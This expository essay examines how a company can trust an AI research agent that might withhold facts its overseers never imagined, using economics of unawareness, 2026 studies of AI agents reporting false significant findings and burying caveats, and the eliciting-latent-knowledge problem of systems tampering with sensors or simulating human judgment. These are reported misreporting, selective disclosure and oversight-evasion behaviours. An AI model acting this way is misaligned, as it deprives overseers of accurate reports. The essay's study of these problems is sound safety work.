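A company that cannot estimate h might copy the buyer in the certificate game and assume the worst. This works for the buyer because the certified range has a lowest value, which the seller can raise. When the company cannot name the facts in question, the worst case is as bad as anything it can fear, and nothing the agent shows can rule that case out.

The company then responds the same way to every report. Whether a compound has ten favorable findings or a thousand, in the worst case some unnamed fact makes it lethal, so the company rejects it. An agent that expects this has no reason to report carefully. The result is the uninformative equilibrium that Milgrom had to exclude, except that here the company ignores the agent out of caution.

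It is also unclear whether assuming the worst favors rejecting the agent's proposals. The company's existing treatment may have unnamed defects, as may leaving the patients untreated. An unnamed fact could also reverse the agent's advice *against* a compound. The company cannot rank its options if it assumes the worst about all of them, and assuming the worst only about the agent's proposals amounts to deciding to continue as before.

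Some formal models of choice under unawareness come close to this. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe a model by Grant and Quiggin in which surprises have no probability at all. Any action that might bring an unfavorable surprise ranks below every action that cannot bring a surprise, however poor the second is. A patient who reasoned like this would choose a familiar drug that hardly ever works over a new one that nearly always does. Avoiding such conclusions requires giving unnamed facts some weight, but not enough to override everything else, and the company then needs a basis for choosing that weight.

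### Where a probability for the unnamed could come from

The company may be able to give q a value even though it can't say what q is the probability *of*, since people often do something similar. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about reasoning with limited awareness, gives the example of someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work. She can give a probability to "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. Steele and Stefánsson think this differs only in degree from a hypothesis about possibilities she cannot describe.

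Philosophers of science call such a hypothesis, which covers every possibility nobody has named, a *catch-all*. Abner Shimony included it in his 1970 account of scientific inference, which let scientists admit that the true theory might not be among those anyone had proposed. A catch-all is awkward to reason with because, to update on a favorable assay, the company would have to know how probable that result is if an unnamed hazard exists, and that depends on the hazard. A compound with the breath hazard would pass a liver assay as easily as a safe one, while a compound with some other unnamed defect might fail.

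Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. This history is a good reason to take unnamed possibilities seriously and not set q at zero. It helps much less in choosing between 0.1 and 0.5, since Stanford's cases are fundamental theories and the company needs a rate for drug recommendations.

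Steele and Stefánsson object to a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because making sense of it would require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which by assumption a person lacks. They replace it with a *subjective* catch-all, which stands for the possibilities she suspects she has left out and might later be able to spell out. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under every contingency she can name and still decide against it, because she gives enough probability to something she cannot name and expects it to be bad. She can base this expectation on experience, such as the unforeseen damage that earlier technologies did to natural and social systems.

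This is a reasonable model of general suspicion, and it shows that a suspicious company need not be confused. But a subjective catch-all extends only as far as the company's suspicions, and it may also miss unfamiliar facts that lie inside familiar outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish discovering a new possibility from discovering that a known one divides into several. The breath hazard divides a known possibility, because the company's list of outcomes counts a patient who recovers while his wife falls ill as a success. A company that reserves 20% for "neither success nor failure" has therefore set nothing aside for it. Steele and Stefánsson concede that when a person suspects all of her possibilities could divide in some way she has not thought of, her preferences do not reveal how she regards what she is missing.

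They also propose that people who expect their awareness to grow should set their current probabilities equal to the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. Suppose the company expects an outside specialist to explain the agent's methods next year. It thinks there is a one in four chance that its probability of a reversing fact will then be 0.5, and a three in four chance that it will be 0.1. Its value for q today should be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If it uses 0.05 today, it is ignoring what it expects to learn.

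The rule makes the company's estimates consistent with each other, but it cannot make them accurate. It also applies only if the company trusts its better-informed future self, and Steele and Stefánsson make an exception for experiences that distort judgment, such as taking mind-altering drugs. A similar exception seems right if the agent teaches the company the new concepts. A self-interested agent introduces the ideas that help it, so the company would know more afterwards but might judge the agent's compounds less well.

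### Reading the probability off choices

Karni and Vierø add a consequence meaning "none of the above" to a decision maker's list. They show that, if her preferences satisfy certain conditions, her choices reveal both how likely she thinks this consequence is and how much she fears or welcomes it. Their example has two drugs for the same condition, an old one used for years and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Each can succeed, fail or do something nobody has foreseen, so there are nine combinations, of which only four are fully describable. The patient may be sure that the old drug will do nothing unforeseen but unsure about the new one.

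The patient's choices could reveal this. Suppose the old drug succeeds 60% of the time and fails 40%, while the new drug succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% and does something unforeseen 10%. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The patient would bet on the new drug to succeed, but she would rather take the old one if she values an unforeseen outcome below −1. Someone who thought that success and failure were the only possibilities would never bet on one drug and take the other, so an observer who sees the patient do this can conclude that she is allowing for something she cannot describe.

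The method lets the observer infer what the patient believes, but it gives the patient no reason to believe it. A company deciding whether to follow its agent can't infer q from its own choices, because it needs q to make them. Karni and Vierø also require anyone offering a bet to be able to settle it, so their decision makers can only bet on an unforeseen consequence in cases where one comes to light. If the agent's silence keeps a reversing fact from ever coming to light, anyone who bet that the fact existed would lose despite being right.

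Learning a fact one had not imagined can make further surprises seem less likely, more likely or as likely as before. Karni and Vierø's theory allows all three, while applying reverse Bayesianism to the possibilities that could already be described. They compare the exploration of the Earth, where each new region left fewer to find, with the discoveries of atoms and the structure of DNA, which opened up new questions and showed that people had been more ignorant than they thought.

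Suppose the company assigns a total probability of 0.8 to the possibilities it can describe and q = 0.2 to unnamed ones, then learns of the breath hazard and assigns it 0.05. If the company thinks it is as ignorant as before, q stays at 0.2, and the old describable possibilities shrink proportionally so that they total 0.75. If it thinks its list is now nearly complete, q should fall. If it concludes that it had been missing a whole class of hazards to other people, q should rise. The theory is equally consistent with both reactions.

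Statisticians have formulas for the chance that the next thing they sample will be of a new kind. They developed some of these for biologists who keep finding new species. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows what a person's preferences must be like for her beliefs to follow such a formula. In one widely used version, after T observations, k of which were of a kind not seen before, the chance that the next one is also new is

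(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

The parameter θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much each past novelty raises her expectation of more. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in the nineteenth century.

Suppose the company reviews 100 drugs that failed and finds 12 different causes. De Morgan's rule gives a chance of about 1% that the next failure will have a new cause. With θ = 10 the chance is 9%, and with θ = 10 and α = 0.5 it is 15%. The same record can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of fifteen, depending on θ and α, which are themselves beliefs. To get q, the company would also have to multiply the answer by the share of drugs that fail.

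Even if the company could agree on the two numbers, these formulas would still assume that each observation comes about in a similar way, so that the order in which new and familiar kinds appear does not matter. An advisor who chooses which compounds to propose and which facts to mention breaks this assumption. The record also includes only the causes that somebody identified, so it omits every fact that an advisor successfully concealed.

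### Counting outcomes instead

A more practical reply avoids estimating q and h separately. The company cares about hazards only because they make compounds turn out badly, and it can see how compounds turn out without understanding why. Economists make a similar assumption when they model contracts. In Tirole's model, the parties know what each outcome would be worth to them, although they cannot describe the contingencies that would lead to it. So the company could count how often approving a compound on the agent's advice proved to be a mistake.

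Suppose the company has approved 300 comparable compounds and none has gone wrong. If approvals went wrong independently at a rate r, the chance of 300 good ones in a row would be (1 − r)^300, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of treatments, if no event occurs among n patients and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* presents the rule as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and adds that their absence does not show the drug is free of them.

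The count measures what the company needs to know, the chance of a reversing fact after the agent has said that there is nothing more. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, approval is worthwhile if this chance is below 1 in 11, and 32 approvals without a mistake show that at 95% confidence. The test also exposes bad agents quickly. If one compound in five has a reversing fact and the agent never mentions any, the first mistake comes, on average, with the fifth approval, and the chance of 32 clean approvals is below 0.1%. For routine advice whose results arrive soon, this is probably the best protection available to a company that does not understand its advisor. But it depends on three conditions, and a superhuman research agent could fail to meet any of them.

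*Mistakes have to become visible.* If the company would notice only half of its mistakes, 300 clean approvals limit the true rate to 2%. If it would notice one in ten, the limit is about 10%, which is too high to justify approval in the example. If it would notice one in a hundred, the limit is 99%, and the record is useless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long, before interpreting a count of zero. *Missing data as data* makes the same point: a report of no burglaries from 99% of a population is much better evidence than one from 10%, though the reports have to be truthful in either case.

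Unnamed hazards are unlikely to meet this condition. The wife who falls ill from her husband's breath sees a different doctor, who has no reason to ask what her husband is taking, and the company's follow-up covers only patients. The company doesn't know what to watch for, so it can't estimate what share of its mistakes it would notice. An agent that wanted a clean record could make this worse by disclosing flaws that would show within a year and withholding those that would take twenty. Its record would stay clean for a long time, and the company couldn't tell it from an honest agent's.

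Where failures become visible, the company can ask for a warranty as well as a count. Grossman's warranty covers unnamed facts too, because it pays out on a failure whatever the cause. It is the nearest substitute for the missing certificate of completeness, since only an advisor who knows of a reversing fact expects to pay. If acceptance is worth 1 to the advisor and one failure in ten comes to light, the payment has to exceed 10 to deter concealment. For a research agent, the developer would pay. That gives the developer a reason to build a candid agent, but it may not affect what the agent itself does.

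*The stakes have to be comparable.* Suppose a reversing fact would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, because the compound is for a whole population rather than a few patients. Approval is then worthwhile only if the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which takes around 3,000 clean approvals to establish. After 300 clean approvals, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean an average loss of about 9 per compound. No company has thousands of decisions of that size to learn from, and small ones may be a poor guide, since an agent could behave well in all of them and conceal a fact only when it had a lot to gain.

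*The advisor and its task have to stay the same.* If the developer retrains the agent, the company strictly has to start counting again, and after 100 clean approvals the limit is 3%. Even if the agent is unchanged, a new kind of task is a problem, because the company can't tell from the record why the approvals were clean. Perhaps fewer than 1% of the compounds had a reversing fact and the agent would never have mentioned one, or perhaps 20% did and the agent volunteered at least 96% of them. Both explanations fit 300 clean approvals. If the company now moves to a field where 20% of compounds have reversing facts, mistakes will stay at about 1% or less if the agent volunteers those facts as in the second case, but jump to 20% if it never mentions them.

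The company could try to tell these two agents apart by looking at the compounds it did not approve. To reach 300 silent cases, the forthcoming agent would have examined about 370 compounds and volunteered a damaging fact nobody had asked about in some 70 of them. The other agent would have volunteered none. Such a record is better evidence of candor than a stream of helpful new ideas, because the agent lost a recommendation each time it disclosed one of these facts. But the company could conclude from it only that the agent reports the kinds of damaging fact it has reported so far. An agent could build the same record by disclosing the facts it expected the company to discover anyway.

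## What AI research agents report, omit and leave unchecked

The drug company's agent is invented, but by the end of 2026 AI agents were doing a good deal of research, including analyzing data, writing software and proving theorems. Researchers had begun to measure what these agents leave out of their reports and how much of their output people read. Most of this evidence concerns two of the four cases described earlier, in which the agent omits or plays down a familiar kind of result, or includes it where few people will look. Much less evidence exists about facts that overseers could not have conceived of, partly because studies that would find them are hard to design.

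### One finding out of hundreds

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 randomized trials of a program that helps people into work, with 2,000 participants in each, and set every effect of the program to zero. They gave each dataset to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs its own code, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months after the program. The agent could pick any outcome, restrict the sample and choose the details of the regression.

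By convention, a finding is statistically significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong when there is no effect, is below 0.05. If there is no effect, a test chosen before seeing the data would therefore give a false finding 5% of the time, but the agents produced false findings far more often.

| Agent | Share of no-effect datasets on which it reported a significant finding |
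|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Such rates are easy to reach. Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 tests, and if the tests were independent, at least one would be significant in 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%, of datasets, before the agent tried any subgroups. By their own count, Sol, Sonnet and Opus ran far more tests, with medians of 312 to 378, and 312 tests of nonexistent effects produce about 16 significant results on average.

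The researchers also ran trials in which the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. Luna then reported a significant finding on all 99 usable datasets, compared with 97 of 99 when the program had no effect. The likelihood ratio of such a report is about 1.02, so a reader who sees only the headline learns almost nothing, just as a reader learns almost nothing from ten favorable facts reported by an agent that may have a hundred. For a test of employment chosen in advance, the ratio would be about 16.

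Checking the reported analysis does not reveal selective reporting. Gunsilius and colleagues also had Luna estimate how a minimum-wage increase affected employment, 3,000 times on different random portions of a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants. A stronger model judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. Yet Luna chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not.

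### Caveats in the wrong place

In the simulated trials, the prompt encouraged agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always corrected for the number of tests they had run, and Luna did so for 58% of its significant findings. But no agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its headline result. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25% of the written reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening, and 31 to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding.

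This resembles the bad liver result on page 31,000 more than outright concealment, and a reader can handle it the same way, by asking for the corrected figure in the first line. One agent in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) even put the contrary evidence next to its conclusion. It analyzed how 629 children copied other people's choices and found essentially no evidence that this changed with age, but still answered "yes" because preference for the majority varied between cultures.

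In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analyzed, and each did the task 20 times. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 10% of its runs. When the prompt told it to select supportive results, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. It reached the new verdicts by leaving out the decision rule, which states in advance what pattern of estimates would count as support. Codex did not reverse its verdicts in this way.

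The prompts asked for a compelling or supportive result and the agents supplied one, so these experiments do not show agents pursuing hidden aims. The reports mislead later readers who have not seen the prompt, such as a board reading a summary that its own research department requested. An agent whose training had given it a preference for positive findings would not need to be asked for them, but these studies were not designed to test for that.

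The behavior also varies from task to task. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that assigned agents political views on immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration views found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views found significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned views. Sonnet 5.5 also refused to lead with the most compelling result in the minimum-wage task, saying that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. But Sonnet 5.5 and Luna reported false findings in 74% and 98% of the simulated trials. A company that had seen Sonnet 5.5 refuse in one task could easily have trusted it too much in another.

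### Running the advisor again

A receiver can make a coding agent forget its work and start over, which it cannot do with Grossman's apple seller. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result.

1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports an analysis with p-value p.
2. The researchers draw many random portions of the data and run that same analysis on each. A portion is favorable if the p-value there is p or lower.
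3. They give each portion to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.

Let a be the share of favorable portions on which the agent repeats its choice, and b the share of the others. The corrected p-value is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If the result did not influence the choice, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. In a task where Luna prepared a brief for a pro-immigration think tank, it reported an analysis with p = 0.0123. It chose that analysis again on 79 of 500 favorable portions and 32 of 500 others, so the corrected p-value is about 0.03. In the simulated trials, where the agents selected much more strongly, the correction typically multiplied the p-value by 19, and the rate of false findings fell from 98% to about 5%. With the correction, some real findings no longer pass. The corrected test detected the 6.2-point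 effect on employment in half of the datasets, while a test chosen in advance detected it in 79%.

Replaying an agent shows what it would have done with different data, which a complete log of its tests does not. Suppose an agent tests a program's effect on teenagers, reports the result if it is significant, and otherwise tests adults. When the first test succeeds, the log contains a single test. But the procedure gives a false finding in 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of datasets, because the agent would have tried again if the first test had failed. The number of tests therefore also depends on the data. When Gunsilius and colleagues scrambled the minimum-wage data so that there was no effect, Sol counted from 12 to 1,252 tests. A company that requires a continuous log from its agent also has to fix the order of the experiments in advance, as it would in the fund manager's case.

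The method needs an agent that describes its own analysis accurately and makes the same choice reasonably often. It gave no estimate in 19 of 99 simulated trials because no replay repeated the original analysis. It also took hundreds of replays per finding, and 3,000 in the minimum-wage task, which is feasible for a regression but not for a year of laboratory work. The method tests only the claim that the agent reported. If the agent had noticed the breath hazard and left it out, replays would reveal it only if one of the copies happened to mention it.

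### More work than people read

Skeptical inference requires someone to read the report and notice what is missing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Between early 2025 and April 2026, AI tools came to write about 90% of them. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over that period, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

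The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not become lazier, but the amount of code that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

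He and colleagues found no increase in how often developers had to undo changes, which they take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Some defects may not have surfaced yet, since a change is undone only when somebody notices a mistake. He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people write with AI close without explicit review, and that contributors who do not own the code get approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. So AI-written code seems to take more effort to review properly, and there is now much more of it. These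 findings show that putting a fact in the record no longer means a person will see it, but they don't show agents taking advantage of unread code to hide anything.

Research reports take longer to check than most code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The researchers who wrote those papers had worked on the questions for months, and they reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. They scored the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agent had done all the engineering itself, but it presented negative results as real findings when the tests were too small to be informative. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers raised, but the agent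 added caveats and continued in the same direction. A second model produced similar results on one of the questions.

Experts in the exact question needed days of reading to establish this. Ordinary conference reviewers have a few hours, and the conference in question tells them not to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each weak paper had a one-in-four chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would get at least one accepted 94% of the time. A developer who announced only the acceptances would be disclosing selectively, even if the agent had omitted nothing.

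### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check some of the work that no person has read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says that some results without such a version could contain errors. A day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, the Techno-Science article reports.

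If each family has one main result, people have to check about 215 results by hand. At one month each, this would take an expert about 18 years. Mathematicians have the concepts to understand what these results claim, so the difficulty is again mostly time.

A machine-checked proof gives the receiver hard evidence that a claim follows from its premises, even if the receiver cannot follow the argument. Grossman's doctor would have had to put his patient through medical school to prove his contribution, but a mathematician with a Lean proof only needs the reader to understand the statement. The reader can also search for gaps, because Lean marks an unproved step with the word "sorry". Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained no such gaps.

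Reporting only successes can also make a p-value misleading, but it doesn't make a proof less valid. If a model fails on 3,999 problems and proves one theorem, that theorem is as true as if the model had attempted nothing else. Willison (2026) complained that the August release did not include the number of problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters for judging the model's ability and cost, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

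Checking a proof cannot confirm an account of how it was produced. OpenAI said nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

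A checker also cannot establish that the premises are true, or that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. Suppose the research agent proves that the compound's concentration in the blood stays below a toxic level if the patient clears the drug at a certain rate. The checker can confirm the proof, but the company still has to find out whether its patients clear the drug that fast, and whether the agent's definition of "toxic" covers harm to anything besides the liver.

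The agent might also have a second, equally valid proof that the concentration becomes dangerous in anyone who clears the drug slightly more slowly. Neither theorem covers patients' breath. If the agent withholds the second proof, the first still passes, because the checker examines the theorems it receives and has no list of those it should have received. Proof checking therefore enforces the rule that advisors cannot fake evidence, but leaves the advisor as free as before to choose what to show.

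### Facts that overseers could not have conceived of

None of these studies looked for kinds of facts that overseers had not imagined, and their designs would probably have missed them. Gunsilius and colleagues wrote the list of variables they gave the agents. OpenAI chose the problems for its model. Kirgis and colleagues used questions that people had already answered. When people set the question, an agent's answer will mostly be in terms they know, and a study that compares the answer with what people expect cannot count anything outside those expectations.

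The two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues give slight evidence that the agents had not yet surpassed their overseers. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, and the authors rated their confidence in their reviews at 4 and 5 out of 5. The authors also complained that the writing was dense and that it was hard to tell what mattered, but these are problems of presentation.

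The mathematical results point the other way, if they hold up. A model that solves problems specialists have failed to solve for decades may well have used ideas they lacked. People can learn the ideas that appear in a published proof, given time, but ideas that the model came across and did not write down are harder to trace. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families, so readers have little beyond the finished manuscripts for the other 362.

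Researchers could adapt Li and Schipper's experiment to test whether an agent discloses a simple hazard that its overseer has never thought of. They would put the hazard in the agent's data and set up the task so that mentioning it would lose the agent the recommendation. For a fact that takes a year to understand, a layperson could play the overseer while an expert checked what the agent left out. Both experiments would measure how agents treat people who know less than the experimenters. Applying the results to a superhuman agent would require assuming that it treats experts the same way when they are the ones who know less, and no experimenter could check that.

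## Asking a system what it knows: eliciting latent knowledge

So far the company has worked with whatever the agent chose to report. Unlike Grossman's apple buyers, it can also have the agent's developer train the system to answer questions. If the training worked, the company could ask whether the compound is safe instead of drawing conclusions from silence. But people can only reward correct answers to questions they can check, and the company most needs answers to questions it can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including what people can't check.

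### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but most of what the building's machinery does is too complicated for them to follow. The system uses a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system rates many sequences by how good their predicted footage would look to a person, and carries out the one with the highest rating.

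Some sequences look good on camera without protecting the diamond. The machinery might replace it with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to deceive, because it searches for sequences whose footage looks good, and tampering produces such footage. Christiano and colleagues doubt that more cameras would be enough, because a sufficiently capable system might get around them too, and people would be in a permanent contest with their own security system.

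However, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing the diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must have worked out what the thief did to the camera. The developer could therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the system trained to answer people's questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Someone could then ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if that person never learned how the tampering worked.

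### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI system could operate the vault, so that anyone watching would notice its attempts at tampering. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to detect.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* reads the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

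| What happens to the diamond | In the training data? | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a crude fake that viewers notice | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that viewers cannot detect | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the training never covers. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the training favors the simulator. Suppose they get 1% of the labels wrong because they always miss a certain kind of fake. The simulator misses the same fakes and scores 100%, while the translator reports them correctly and scores 99%.

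Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, any method that does not favor one system over another when both perform equally well in training may still produce a simulator. A solution must therefore favor the translator on some basis other than its answers.

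The second theorem and the arguments in the 2021 report show that a simulator is possible, but not that it is likely. In the report, Christiano and colleagues have one side propose a training method and the other describe a case in which it would fail. They want a method that works in the worst case, so a single coherent case defeats a proposal, however improbable that case is. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already models the scene, but they have no argument that it must.

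### Better-informed labels

Developers could try to separate the two reporters by collecting harder training data. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case with what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, but the viewers think of only three. If the operator exploits a different one, the viewers see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates these viewers will get this case wrong, so training will penalize it.

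But a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all hundred flaws will get the case right, and will fail only when the system exploits something that no one knows, such as an undiscovered fact about transistors. AI assistants could teach people more physics, perhaps after training through debate between systems, and people could then label more cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would close the gap. A model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can explain why, so the system could learn faster than anyone can teach people what it has learned. Each improvement in the labels only rules out reporters that simulate people who knew less.

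### Matching two sets of concepts

People might instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", so people who used it could predict the footage without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe. An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which a person or system represents the world, and finding which parts of a system's model correspond to the things people talk about is called *ontology identification*. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 paper, describes this matching as the core difficulty.

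The system's concepts could be finer than people's, for instance if it models the world as atoms and people model it as solid objects. Its concepts could also be coarser. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without considering what any individual believes. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the concepts are neither finer nor coarser than people's and may not even look like concepts to a person.

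The economic models of unawareness avoid this problem by assumption. In the state spaces of Heifetz and colleagues, deleting the missing terms turns the agent's description into the company's. The direct translator would have to learn the mapping between descriptions from data, and that mapping may be extremely complicated if the mismatch is messy. Friedl and colleagues also avoid the issue, by assuming that people and the system use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the system's model.

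### Penalizing complexity and penalizing computation

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, the developer can try to choose between them by how they work. The developer can add a penalty for some feature of the reporter, so that training selects the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity can favor the translator over the human simulator, but it may favor the simulator when the predictor is very large. The simulator has to contain everything about how a person reasons, while the translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into people's. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes a million numbers to describe how a person reasons about the vault, and that the translator needs 200,000 numbers for each level of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and people's. If the predictor reasons about molecules and people reason about objects, there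 may be only one or two levels, and the translator is much simpler. With six levels, the translator needs 1.2 million numbers and the penalty favors the simulator. The translator may have to grow with the predictor, but the simulator stays the same size because it depends only on people.

Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, such as where the diamond is. A translator would then need only a few entries of the dictionary, while a simulator might still need most of a person's reasoning. The predictor would have to be larger before the translator became more complex than the simulator, but with a large enough predictor this would still happen.

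Another proposal is to penalize computation time. A simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. The computation this saves could grow with the predictor's size, so the penalty avoids part of the previous counterexample. A new counterexample is that simulating a person may take only a small, fixed amount of computation, while a predictor with ten trillion variables could make even looking things up slow.

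The simulator can score well in training without reasoning perfectly about the world, which would take a lot of computation because it includes tasks such as breaking codes. A message in an unbreakable code would not help to separate the simulator from the translator, because the translator could not read it either. The developer would need training cases that take a person a lot of computation to work out, whose answers the translator can read off directly, and for which people still know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone could assemble such a dataset, and they say this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones.

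### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample the center had listed so far, even if it did not solve the problem. The center found a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

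The most popular winning idea was to train the reporter to be useful to another AI system, for instance one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. True answers should be more useful for this than a person's guesses. But the reporter could send the other system coded information through its choice of words. Even if the developer allowed only short, consistent answers, the reporter could still hide information in answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

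Another idea is to penalize abrupt changes in the answers, because small changes in the world should usually lead to small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera ten times, faster each time, and only the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. The translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the predictor may store information as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The translator's answers would then also change abruptly in response to small changes in the predictor's state.

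Several proposals would penalize a reporter for reading too much of the predictor's calculation. The penalty is meant to favor the translator, which can stop as soon as the diamond's fate is settled, over the simulator, which has to wait for the final footage. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the people watching are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided, so the simulator can answer sooner than the translator.

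The center said most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. In the 2021 report, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still had no solution but hoped their formal definitions would help others find one.

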